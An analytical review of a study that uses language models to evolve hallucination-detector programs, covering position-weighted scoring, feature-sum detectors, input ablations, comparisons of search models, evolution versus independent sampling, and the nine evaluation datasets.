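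In some fields, restricting what a program can do limits how much it can improve. When Dwivedula and colleagues allowed their cache rules to choose only among eight objects already picked by a standard rule, the false memory reports disappeared, but so did most of the improvement. A detector loses less from such limits because it only turns a fixed set of numbers into a score. The researchers evolving the detector could keep the labels in a separate process and reject missing scores without ruling out any useful formula.

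Neither measure would stop a program from using length or the position of the answer. Such a program breaks no rule, so there would be no reason for an automatic check for exploits to reject it. Only testing on claims written in other ways can show whether these features help more generally.

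## What kinds of scoring programs does the search find?

Several of the best programs that gpt-oss-120B wrote treat late tokens differently from early ones, which helps because PopQA claims tend to end with the answer. These programs are short, while the Claude models wrote much longer ones, most of which are weighted sums of 10 to 30 features. Seleznyov and colleagues label each detector by the source of its search model, so Evo-Gpt-1 comes from gpt-oss-120B and Evo-Anth-1 from one of Anthropic's Claude models.

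### Short programs that use token position

Evo-Gpt-1 and Evo-Gpt-2 multiply each token's log-probability by a weight that grows exponentially toward the end of the claim. Evo-Gpt-3 computes the correlation between log-probability and token position and reverses its sign, so a claim gets a high score if its tokens become less probable as it goes on.

Seleznyov and colleagues describe these programs in words, so the Python here is our reconstruction. We chose weights that double at each token because they are easy to follow.

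```python
import numpy as np

def exponential_weights(logprobs):
    w = 2.0 ** np.arange(len(logprobs))
    return -np.sum(w * logprobs) / np.sum(w)

def negated_correlation(logprobs):
    positions = np.arange(len(logprobs))
    return -np.corrcoef(logprobs, positions)[0, 1]
```

Suppose a claim has five tokens with log-probabilities −3.0, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. The model gave the first token a probability of only about 5 percent and the rest much higher probabilities. A second claim has the same numbers in reverse order, so the unlikely token comes last. Both lists add up to −4.0, so Sequence Probability gives both claims a score of 4.0. Perplexity also gives them equal scores.

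The exponential weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, each divided by their total, 31. The two scores are:

surprise first: (1 × 3.0 + 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.2 + 16 × 0.4) / 31 = 12.2 / 31 = 0.39

surprise last: (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.2 + 16 × 3.0) / 31 = 51.2 / 31 = 1.65

To compute the correlation, we first subtract each list's average from its entries. The positions become −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the first claim's log-probabilities become −2.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The products of matching entries add up to 5.2. The squares add up to 10 for the positions and 6.08 for the log-probabilities, so the correlation is 5.2 / √(10 × 6.08) = 0.67. With the sign reversed, the first claim scores −0.67 and its mirror image scores 0.67.

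| Score | Surprise first | Surprise last |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence Probability | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Exponential weights | 0.39 | 1.65 |
| Negated correlation | −0.67 | 0.67 |

Both position-based programs give the claim with the surprising ending a higher score. But the correlation depends only on the trend of the log-probabilities, not their size. A claim with log-probabilities of −0.01, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.05 would get the highest possible score, 1, although the model gave every token a probability of at least 95 percent. A claim whose log-probabilities rose from −5 to −1 in equal steps would get the lowest, −1, although the model gave most of its tokens low probabilities. Even so, Evo-Gpt-3's average over the nine datasets was only 0.2 points below Evo-Gpt-1's.

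The real exponential weights probably grow more slowly than the doubling weights in our example. Seleznyov and colleagues found that, compared with linear weights (1, 2, 3 and so on), their exponential weights put more emphasis on the last tokens, especially in short claims. With doubling, the difference would be larger in long claims. The last token would get 52 percent of the total weight in a claim of five tokens, compared with 33 percent under linear weights. In a claim of 25 tokens, the figures would be 50 and 8 percent. The published description fits better if the weight depends on how far through the claim a token comes, as in exp(3i/n) for token i of n. This is our inference, and only the code could confirm it.

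### Why late tokens help, and when they would not

Other research suggests that the useful signal is in the answer, wherever it appears. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained classifiers on a model's hidden states at different tokens and found that information about truthfulness peaks at the exact answer. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) found that a single position can be enough. It measured entropy over the 100 most probable candidates for the first meaningful token of an answer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering 1,000 PopQA questions, this score had a ROC-AUC of 88.7. A method that sampled ten more answers and checked whether they agreed in meaning reached 87.4, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures can't be compared with the results on PopQA claims, because the inputs and labels were different.

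Gabriel and Wang's software could locate the start of the answer because the model was responding to a question. A claim has no such marker, so a program that favours late tokens relies on the answer coming last. That suits PopQA claims, but it would fail on an example from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), where the answer to a question about South Carolina's capital begins "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education". The key word, "Columbia", comes third and is followed by a long, easily predicted description.

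In long answers, entropy is also a weak signal after the first token of a false passage, even at the end of a claim. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied text in which annotators had marked the false passages, typically six to eight tokens long. With four models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, entropy at the first token of a false passage separated it from correct text with a ROC-AUC of nearly 80. The figure was only slightly above 50 for later tokens in the same passage, because the rest of a wrong name, for example, is easier to predict once the model has processed its beginning.

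In the claim "The father of Sybilla of Normandy is Rollo of Normandy", "Rollo" identifies the father, and "of Normandy" is then easy to predict. If each word is one token, weights that double from each token to the next give "Rollo" about an eighth of the total weight and the two words after it three quarters. If the claim ends with a full stop, the full stop alone gets half and the share for "Rollo" falls to a sixteenth. Weights that rise more slowly would reduce this problem, but any weights that keep rising to the end give the last token of a name more weight than the first.

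The search might have found different kinds of programs with other data. When Seleznyov and colleagues ran it on question answering and summarization, two of the resulting programs multiplied Sequence Probability by another quantity, mean token entropy in one and expected rank in the other. Judging by their names, neither quantity seems to involve position weighting. This is consistent with the idea that position weighting comes from how PopQA claims are worded, but the evidence is weak because those runs also differed in task and fitness measure.

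People have designed detectors that use similar ideas. *HALT* (2026) treats log-probabilities as a time series, with 25 numbers for each token, including one that measures how the model's certainty has changed since the previous token. gpt-oss-120B contributed very simple versions of this idea that work without any fitted weights beyond the constants in the code.

### Weighted sums of many features

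The best Claude program, Evo-Anth-1, is essentially a linear model with 36 features:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₃₆f₃₆

Each f is a number the program computes from the claim's token statistics, and each w is a fixed weight written into the code. The search model had to come up with both the features and the weights. Seleznyov and colleagues report that no single feature dominates, but do not list the 36 features.

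*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a hand-designed example of such features. It summarizes the token probabilities in each step of a model's reasoning with 32 numbers, including the mean, median, minimum and maximum, the share of tokens above or below certain thresholds, the average over the final third, and the largest jump or drop between neighbouring tokens.

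An invented program with four features, applied to the two five-token claims from before, shows how the sum works. "Surprise" here means the log-probability without its minus sign.

| Feature | Weight | Surprise first | Surprise last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprise | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Largest surprise | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average surprise of the last two tokens | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Largest rise in surprise between neighbours | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
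| Weighted sum | | 1.02 | 1.80 |

The two features that ignore order contribute the same amount to both claims, so the other two separate them. If the answer came in the middle of the claim, the average of the last two tokens would miss it, but the largest rise could still find it. A sum of varied features can therefore depend less on one style of claim than a single position rule does. This may help explain why Claude's long programs did well, though Seleznyov and colleagues have not tested it.

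A 36-term program is hard to interpret because its features overlap. If the average surprise of the last two tokens nearly equals the average over the final third for most claims, then weights of 0.5 and −0.3 on these two features have almost the same effect as weights of 0.2 and 0. A reader who saw the −0.3 might wrongly conclude that a surprising ending makes a claim look more reliable. In the study, refitting the weights by logistic regression gave very different values with similar overall performance, so the individual weights in Evo-Anth-1 probably mean little. Removing one feature, or one group of related features, and measuring how much the score drops would be more informative, but the paper does not include such a test.

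Adding more probability-based scores does not guarantee an improvement. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers on six hand-made scores that need only one answer from the model, such as sequence probability, the lowest token probability and mean token entropy. They tested these combinations with four commercial models on five datasets. The best combination beat the best single score in only 11 of 20 cases, and many differences were a point or less. Combinations that used only scores comparing several sampled answers beat the best single score in 19 of 20 cases.

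Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the six probability scores are too alike to add much to one another. None of them depends on token order. Claude's features may have helped because they were more varied, but checking this would require the full list. The comparison between single scores and combinations also favors single scores a little, because Chauhan and colleagues picked the best one by its performance on the test data.

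### Which inputs helped the search

Seleznyov and colleagues varied the inputs that the evolved programs could use. In every run, the programs could use each token's log-probability and the entropy at each position. One version added the 512 highest logits at each position, another added the full attention maps, and a third added the hidden states from every token and layer. All these runs used gpt-oss-120B, and the researchers chose programs by validation score. The table also includes changes to the search model's temperature and prompt.

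| Detector or search setting | ROC-AUC on the PopQA test split | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence Probability, no search | 74.1 | 72.7 to 75.4 |
| Search with logits | 78.3 | 76.9 to 79.6 |
| Search with attention maps | 75.1 | 73.8 to 76.7 |
| Search with hidden states | 74.1 | 72.7 to 75.4 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 78.3 | 76.9 to 79.6 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 78.7 | 77.4 to 80.0 |
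| Temperature 1.0 with domain knowledge | 76.8 | 75.5 to 78.0 |

The run with hidden states ended with the same score and interval as Sequence Probability, so it apparently found nothing better than its starting point. Programs that used only attention maps or only hidden states, without token probabilities, performed close to chance.

The search model kept reducing these large inputs to a few crude averages. It used the attention maps to compute the entropy of each token's attention, which measures how widely the attention is spread. It used the hidden states to compute the average distance between the vectors of neighbouring tokens. For a 15-token claim, that distance reduces about two million hidden-state numbers from Llama's 32 layers to a single number.

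Distance also discards direction. A hidden state that moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) travels a distance of 5, and so does one that moves from (0, 0) to (3, −4). If the second number were positive for true claims and negative for false ones, distance would not capture that difference.

Trained detectors show that hidden states contain a strong signal. Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted several to labelled PopQA claims from the same model, and four of them scored between 88.6 and 89.3 on the test split. Sequence Probability scored more than ten points lower in the same paper. Training uses the labels to find which directions in the hidden states separate true claims from false ones. A search model would have to write thousands of suitable weights into its program, guided only by the overall fitness of earlier attempts. The ablation therefore shows only that this search could not make use of hidden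 states.

The same experiment is also weaker evidence for the value of logits than the table suggests. Weighting log-probabilities by position needs no extra inputs, so the search could have discovered it in all three versions. The runs with attention maps and hidden states may have done worse because the additional data led gpt-oss-120B toward unhelpful ideas. The 512 logits may also have contributed little to the program that scored 78.3. Researchers would need a run with only log-probabilities and entropies, and several repeats of each version, to separate these explanations. The confidence intervals account for the sampling of test claims but not for variation between runs of the search.

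### Temperature and domain knowledge

The same limitation affects the comparison of prompts and temperatures, and the gain from a higher temperature is too small to tell us much.

The 1.9-point drop with added domain knowledge is more substantial. We calculate that if the errors in the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, roughly half the drop. Both programs scored the same claims, so their errors are probably positively correlated, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. The program from the prompt with domain knowledge is therefore probably worse than the other one on PopQA claims. It is less clear that the prompt caused this, because another run with the same prompt could have produced a better program.

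An experiment on a geometry problem suggested the opposite. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) used evolutionary search to pack 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. A detailed prompt gave the best known total and suggestions such as placing circles strategically at corners and edges. All three runs with this prompt matched the best result of an earlier study, as did one of three runs with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to be sure that the detailed prompt helped. If the prompts were equally good, all three runs with the detailed prompt would be among the four successes one time in five.

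The two results may differ because human knowledge about circle packing is more reliable than human knowledge about hallucination detectors. People know what efficient packings look like, so the hints describe features of successful solutions. But several elaborate hand-made detector formulas do worse than Sequence Probability on these claims, and advice based on them could mislead a search. This is a guess, because Seleznyov and colleagues do not publish the domain knowledge they added.

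### How different are the programs from Sequence Probability?

Many evolved programs build on Sequence Probability, and some barely change it. Evo-Gpt-9, one of the shortlisted programs, tied with Sequence Probability on all nine datasets, with an average difference of 0.0 points.

To measure how far the other programs had moved from Sequence Probability, Seleznyov and colleagues took 5,536 claims in equal parts from PopQA, X-Fact and UHead, which contains claims from long texts written by a Mistral model. They scored the claims with Sequence Probability and with every candidate from one gpt-oss-120B run, then computed the Spearman correlation between each candidate's scores and those of Sequence Probability. This correlation compares how two detectors rank the claims. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

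Several candidates had correlations near zero, and a few had negative ones, yet they detected false claims about as well as Sequence Probability did. By comparison, *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a study of automatic grading, found that average correlations between hand-made uncertainty scores were generally above 0.5.

Two detectors can both find false claims and still disagree about the ranking, because a ROC-AUC of 74 leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Suppose two detectors both score 74, half the claims are false, and the scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. If the detectors' errors are independent, we calculate a correlation of only about 0.17 between their scores. A correlation near zero is therefore unusual, but both detectors could still be equally useful.

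Pooling three datasets could also have lowered the correlations. Sequence Probability rises with the number of tokens, while a program such as Evo-Gpt-3 does not depend directly on length. Take six invented claims, three from a dataset of short claims and three from one of long claims:

| Claim | Sequence Probability | Other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Short A | 5 | 0.5 |
| Short B | 6 | 0.6 |
| Short C | 7 | 0.7 |
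| Long A | 25 | 0.1 |
| Long B | 26 | 0.2 |
| Long C | 27 | 0.3 |

The detectors rank the claims in the same order within each dataset, so the correlation there is 1, but across all six claims it is −0.54. Some of the low correlations in the study could have a similar cause. Computing them separately for each dataset would show how many do.

A low correlation with Sequence Probability also doesn't mean a program is new. The program could closely resemble perplexity, mean token entropy or another known detector, and the researchers did not publish the same comparison for those. Its ranking could also differ because it exploits the type of question or the wording of the claims, rather than because it detects errors in a different way.

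Gabriel and Wang applied a more demanding test to their own score. Its correlation with the agreement between sampled answers averaged 0.67, and combining the two scores with logistic regression improved ROC-AUC by an average of only 2.1 points over their score alone. They concluded that the two scores contain mostly the same information. They also checked whether their score simply reflected answer length. For Llama on PopQA, its correlation with length was −0.16, which shrank to −0.02 once they accounted for whether the answers were correct.

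Seleznyov and colleagues do not report the same combination test for the evolved programs, though it would take little extra computation because the scores already exist. Under the assumptions behind the 0.17 figure, adding the outputs of two independent detectors that each score 74 would give about 82, well above the 78.7 in the ablation table. If adding a candidate with a correlation near zero brought Sequence Probability close to 82 on new claims, that would be strong evidence that the search had found a signal Sequence Probability lacks. If the gain were only about a point, the candidate's different ranking would be of little practical use.

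## Does the choice of search model matter, and does evolution beat plain sampling?

Claude models wrote better detectors than gpt-oss-120B did, but Seleznyov and colleagues compared the models over few runs and with varying settings. They also ran no control in which a model writes many programs without seeing earlier ones. On other problems, such controls have often nearly matched evolutionary search and have sometimes beaten it.

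### The three-feature limit

Only gpt-oss-120B, among the search models, kept to the prompt's limit of three features. The best Claude program used 36 features and scored 83 on the PopQA test split, compared with 78.7 for the best gpt-oss-120B program in the ablation experiments. Even the weakest of the 30 shortlisted Claude programs averaged 71.0 across nine datasets, slightly above the best gpt-oss-120B program's 70.8. The number of runs doesn't explain this lead, because gpt-oss-120B had twice as many.

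It is harder to tell whether Claude models design better detectors or did better only because they exceeded the feature limit that constrained gpt-oss-120B. A run in which gpt-oss-120B could use 30 features would help separate these explanations, but Seleznyov and colleagues do not report one.

The researchers found Claude's success surprising because classical learning theory predicts that a program with many adjustable parts will fit noise in its training data. They suggest that the search model's prior knowledge, together with selection among whole programs, limits overfitting. A simpler explanation may be that the search had enough data for the number of weights. The researchers drew about 1,800 claims from the PopQA training split for their similarity analysis, so the search dataset has at least that many, or about 50 for each of the 36 weights. We think even ordinary fitting would not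 usually overfit badly at that ratio.

### Do longer programs score higher?

Seleznyov and colleagues tested whether search models could make good use of complexity by computing the Spearman correlation between the candidate programs' line counts and their ROC-AUC scores on the PopQA test split.

As an invented example, take four programs of 10, 25, 40 and 80 lines that score 74, 76, 75 and 79. The ranks by length are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the ranks by score are 1, 3, 2 and 4. With d as the difference between a program's two ranks and n as the number of programs:

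Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

Only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 showed a consistent positive correlation between line count and score. In plots of every candidate from one representative run per model, scores for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.0 rose slightly with length, but outliers obscured this trend in the correlations. The gpt-oss-120B candidates were widely scattered. Other measures of complexity, such as the number of operators in the code, gave the same pattern as line count.

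Opus 4.6, the newest model in the study, did worse than Opus 4.5. Its candidates' scores clustered near 70 and near 50, whatever the programs' length. Even the upper cluster seems to lie below Sequence Probability, the usual starting point, which scores 74.1 on the PopQA test split. Some programs in the lower cluster may have been broken, since a program that gives every claim the same score gets exactly 50, but this is our guess. Seleznyov and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.6 wrote less varied programs, but they have not tested this. Counting near-duplicates among the stored programs would be an easy first check.

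Even a positive correlation between length and performance doesn't prove that the extra lines helped. If the search model adds a few mostly useless lines every round and occasionally improves an important constant, late programs will be both longer and better than early ones. Comparing programs from the same stage of a run, or deleting lines from the best programs and retesting them, would show whether the extra lines help.

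The ten Claude runs covered five models, an average of two runs each, so the drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could come from luck or different settings. Newer models have appeared since, and this small comparison is a poor guide to how they would perform.

### What makes a model good at evolutionary search

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. It put 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, two each from route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and bin packing. Each run had 30 generations, usually of ten new candidates. Every model attempted every task twice from the same starting population, producing about 72,000 candidates in total.

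They also measured how well each model did without evolution, by taking the best of 12 direct attempts. This score partly predicted the final result, but some models with similar direct scores had very different results after evolution. The table gives averages over all tasks for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Best of 12 direct attempts | After the first generation | After the last generation |
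|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 46.5 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 56.9 | 75.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 42.8 | 51.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 45.8 | 59.3 |

Mistral 24B, a mid-sized model, finished first overall. It also did best on bin packing, scoring 92.0 compared with 75.4 for GPT-4o. Bin packing is the most similar of these tasks to detector design because each candidate is a short Python function.

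The best predictor of a run's final score was how often it produced what Zhang and colleagues call a breakthrough, a generation that improves on the best score so far. The breakthrough rate explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the direct attempts did. Novelty, measured as a candidate's distance from the most similar earlier one, explained almost none of it. When searching for a short route through 60 cities, for example, Mistral 7B kept producing unusual routes without improving much, while Gemini 1.5 Pro concentrated on a smaller group of similar routes and kept shortening them. Novelty did make a breakthrough more likely when a generation's candidates were close together, but not when they were widely spread.

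Some of this link is built in, because a best score can rise only through breakthroughs. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a second measure, the local refinement rate, which is how often a model's candidates beat the examples in their own prompts. Models with a rate one standard deviation above average finished about half a standard deviation higher, after adjusting for their direct attempts and the size of their edits. Adding this rate to the regression raised the share of variation explained from 20 to 37 percent. Large edits had seemed harmful, but that effect disappeared once the regression included the refinement rate. This suggests that large edits hurt mainly because they less often improve on the examples in the prompt.

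The researchers then replaced some of a strong refiner's candidates with candidates from a weak refiner that had done about as well in direct attempts. As the weak model's share grew, scores fell steadily on the 60-city route and on bin packing. The effect on prompt writing was smaller and less consistent. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, although the two models could also differ in other ways.

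These findings are consistent with gpt-oss-120B's scattered candidates, which may resemble the drift of weaker optimizers. They also cast doubt on low diversity as the explanation for Opus 4.6's results, since variety alone did not predict success. Opus 4.6 may instead have been poor at improving the programs in its prompts. If Seleznyov and colleagues kept their logs, they could check this by counting how often each model's new programs outperformed the examples it was given.

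### Simple sampling against evolutionary systems

A good search model might not need an evolutionary system. Gideoni and colleagues compared several such systems with two simple alternatives. In independent sampling, the model gets the same task description each time and writes a program from scratch, and the researchers keep the best one. In their sequential loop, the model writes programs in batches, and each prompt for the next batch includes a few earlier programs chosen at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without errors. The loop can start over after several batches.

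They tested these methods in four areas, with a different kind of budget in each:

| Area | Budget | System compared | Independent sampling | Sequential loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | $20 of model use per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Matched or beat it on 4 of 9 | Matched or beat it on 6 of 9 |
| Programs that direct a model through competition mathematics | 50 tested programs, about 60 for ShinkaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | About equal | Not tested |
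| Ten machine-learning contests | 24 hours each | AIDE | Matched or beat it on 2 of 10 | Matched or beat it on 6 of 10 |
| Ten heuristic programming contests | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | Beat it on 8 of 10 | Beat it on 8 of 10 |

ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and AIDE builds a tree of programs for machine-learning contests. In every area, at least one simple method was competitive, but independent sampling alone did badly in the machine-learning contests. Gideoni and colleagues could run ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so a second run might have changed some of those results.

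The problem setup often mattered more than the search method. One task was to lower the bound in a mathematical inequality by choosing the coefficients of a function. All three methods reached 0.3521, the same value as AlphaEvolve. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow more coefficients and avoid numerical errors, all three reached 0.3482. For detectors, the closest equivalent to the problem setup is the researchers' choice of which internal numbers a program may use.

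### Experiments in which selection helped

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, reached a different conclusion when they removed parts of their own system. Their test problem was to pack 26 circles into a square. They compared three ways of choosing the program that the model would edit next:

- Best-of-N always uses the initial program and gives the model no feedback.
- Hill climbing always uses the best program so far.
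- Weighted sampling favors programs that score well and that the system has not yet edited often.

Weighted sampling multiplies a program's performance weight by 1 / (1 + number of edited versions so far). A program with nine edited versions gets a tenth of the weight of an equally good program with none. In the experiment, hill climbing improved quickly and then stalled, weighted sampling kept improving, and best-of-N did worst.

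A filter against near-copies also helped considerably. It turned each program into a list of numbers representing its content and, in the basic version, rejected any program whose similarity to an existing one was above 0.95. Also asking a language model to judge novelty added little. A similar filter might have helped Seleznyov and colleagues, whose search models often wrote the same idea twice.

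Lange and colleagues also compared a single model, GPT-5-nano, with a mixture of models. The mixture did better, especially when the system learned during the run which models produced the largest improvements. Detector designers could therefore use several search models instead of trying to pick the best one in advance.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) provides another case in favor of evolution. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that share a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. All three evolutionary versions kept improving as they used more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few.

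### How both sets of results can be right

One reason for the disagreement is that some proposals use many more tokens than others. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so it is longer than a prompt with only the task description. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, one evolutionary proposal used about as many tokens as six independent samples. Comparing 1,000 proposals with 1,000 samples therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

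With equal tokens and without exploits, evolution's best score was at most 5 percent above that of independent sampling in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, and in one of those 12 sampling was slightly ahead. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution scored 23 to 28 percent higher on these, probably because a good arrangement leaves room for many further improvements. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly leveled off on most tasks, so a larger budget might have widened the gaps.

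The cost difference may be smaller in the detector search because gpt-oss-120B's short programs would add little to a prompt. However, four of Claude's long programs could add a lot.

Another reason is that "evolution" combines several ideas, and some may help more than others. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, compared search methods on 40 heuristic programming contests, giving each method Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 600,000 tokens per problem. Their system, FlashEvolve, uses test results to revise programs in short series, often starting from the best program so far. Independent refinement also uses test results to revise programs, but starts every series from scratch.

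| Search | Programs tested per problem | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |
| One long series of revisions | 36 | 1458 |
| Best-of-N, with no revisions | 96 | 1426 |
| Xu and colleagues' version of ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1402 |

Revising programs helped, but filling prompts with a collection of earlier programs did not. The ShinkaEvolve version tested few programs because each one needed a long prompt, and it also gained less from each program. In an earlier set of runs, it stayed behind FlashEvolve even with twice the tokens. FlashEvolve's advantage over best-of-N is less certain, because on two other benchmarks its lead was too small to rule out chance.

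The contests also gave the model more feedback than the detector search does. The model received run times, error messages and a result for each test case. When Xu and colleagues reduced this to the number of valid cases and a total score, independent refinement fully repaired 36 percent of partly failing programs on its next attempt, down from 52 percent. Final scores also fell, but the drop could be due to chance. The prompt in the detector search, as described, gives only one ROC-AUC for each example program, so revision may help less there.

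Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) found in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* that very simple selection can be enough. They generate 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, keep the best result, and repeat. With the same number of model responses, this method beat repeated sampling on circle packing, but the two did not differ significantly on a problem about sets of integers. Hill climbing may have stalled for Lange and colleagues because their system moved on after each new program, while Beck and colleagues tried 64 or 512 edits before choosing the next program to edit.

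Results also vary widely between runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks. On a task about sending data between clouds, EvoX came last when they compared typical single runs, but first when they compared the best of 40. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 search designs on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model responses. No design was reliably best, and versions of OpenEvolve, another open-source system, generally did worse than simpler designs. The models included gpt-oss-120B, but none of the problems involved detectors.

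### Can evolution take credit for the detectors?

Seleznyov and colleagues showed that the whole procedure found better detectors than Sequence Probability, but not how much evolution contributed. They compared the evolved programs with hand-made formulas, but not with programs the same models could have written independently for the same cost. Their results therefore don't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 could write a good 30-feature detector on its first attempt or only after hundreds of rounds of feedback.

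The best score can rise during a run even when no program builds on another, because drawing more independent samples tends to raise the best score. A rising score is therefore not enough to show that evolution beats plain sampling. In an invented example, independently written programs have an average ROC-AUC of 70, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 10 programs would then score about 74.6 on average, the best of 100 about 77.5, and the best of 1,000 about 79.7.

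Some of the improvement could also come from adjusting constants. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 evolutionary runs and found that about 30 percent of the lines added to programs exactly repeated lines deleted earlier. On mathematical problems, tuning the constants of one intermediate program with a standard method often matched or beat the run's final result. Claude's weighted sums contain many constants, so tuning an early program might have brought similar gains with little computation.

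Studies often leave out an equal-budget control. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which was compared with a random search given the same budget.

The missing control for detectors would be simple to run. The search model would receive the same task description, input list and starting detector, but would not see its earlier programs or their scores. It would keep writing programs until it had used as many tokens as an evolutionary run, and the researchers would choose the best ones on the PopQA validation split as before. Repeating this for each search model would also show whether Claude leads because it writes better programs from the start or because it improves them more. At about $50 per run with Sonnet 4.5, five controls of the same size would cost roughly $250.

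## Do evolved detectors work on datasets the search never used?

On average, most evolved detectors work on datasets the search never used, but the gains are uneven. Seleznyov and colleagues averaged scores over nine datasets and found that all 30 shortlisted Claude detectors beat Sequence Probability, while the gpt-oss-120B detectors had mixed results. The best detector seems to gain most on sentences built from templates, and little or nothing on claims from journalists' fact-checks or from long texts.

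### The nine datasets

The datasets come from the benchmark of Vazhentsev and colleagues, who removed claims that are unclear without context. The table shows how many claims remained. The search used data from PopQA, so only the other eight datasets are unseen.

| Dataset | Claims | Source of the claims | Source of the labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 5,494 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answering short questions | Text-matching rule | "Kwak Hee-ju plays table tennis" |
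| AVeriTeC | 349 | Real statements that fact-checkers investigated | Human annotators | – |
| X-Fact | 1,131 | Real statements in 25 languages | Professional fact-checkers | "Muslim prayers are compulsory in Catholic schools" (mostly false; translated from German) |
| UHead | 921 | Long texts by Mistral 7B Instruct | GPT-4o | A text that mentions "20 Grammy Awards" (false) |
| Cities | 1,496 | Template | List of world cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false) |
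| Companies | 1,200 | Templates | Known facts about each company | "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg" (true) |
| Common Claims | 4,450 | An early GPT-3 model | People | "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" (true) |
| CounterFact | 1,200 | Templates | Known facts about each subject | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish" (true) |
| Wild Hallucinations | 36,427 | Long texts by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using reference documents | – |

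Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built *AVeriTeC* from 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. They did so partly because many older datasets made false claims by altering true sentences, which produces claims unlike those that journalists check. Annotators added missing context to statements such as "we have 21 million unemployed", where a reader can't tell who "we" are. The benchmark uses only claims from the validation set that have a clear verdict. About 70 percent of these are false, because journalists mostly pick doubtful claims to check.

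*X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) contains 31,189 claims from fact-checking websites in languages other than English. Each claim has one of seven labels, including "mostly true", "partly true" and "unverifiable". For example, a Brazilian politician's claim that social security took up 57 percent of the budget is labeled "partly true" because he exaggerated. ROC-AUC needs two classes, so a benchmark that uses it has to merge or drop the labels between true and false.

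UHead and Wild Hallucinations both contain claims from long texts, but about different subjects. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced the UHead dataset and a trained detector of the same name. For the dataset, the researchers asked models to write texts such as biographies and city histories. They chose fairly famous subjects so that the texts would be mostly correct but still contain some errors. Wild Hallucinations covers subjects that people ask about but that have no Wikipedia page.

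Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built Cities by writing one true and one false sentence for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" would be no more likely to be true than any other. They also prepared true-or-false versions of Common Claims and CounterFact from earlier collections. CounterFact pairs a true and a false version of each statement, as Cities does. Common Claims has no template, although Vazhentsev and colleagues list it with the "rule-generated" datasets in their results.

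An average over such different datasets is hard to interpret. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the field for defining correctness in different ways and then comparing the results. In these datasets, "false" can mean that an answer failed to match a reference, that a language model found no support for a claim, or that a journalist rejected it. The average also gives the 349 claims in AVeriTeC as much weight as the 36,427 in Wild Hallucinations.

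### Average scores

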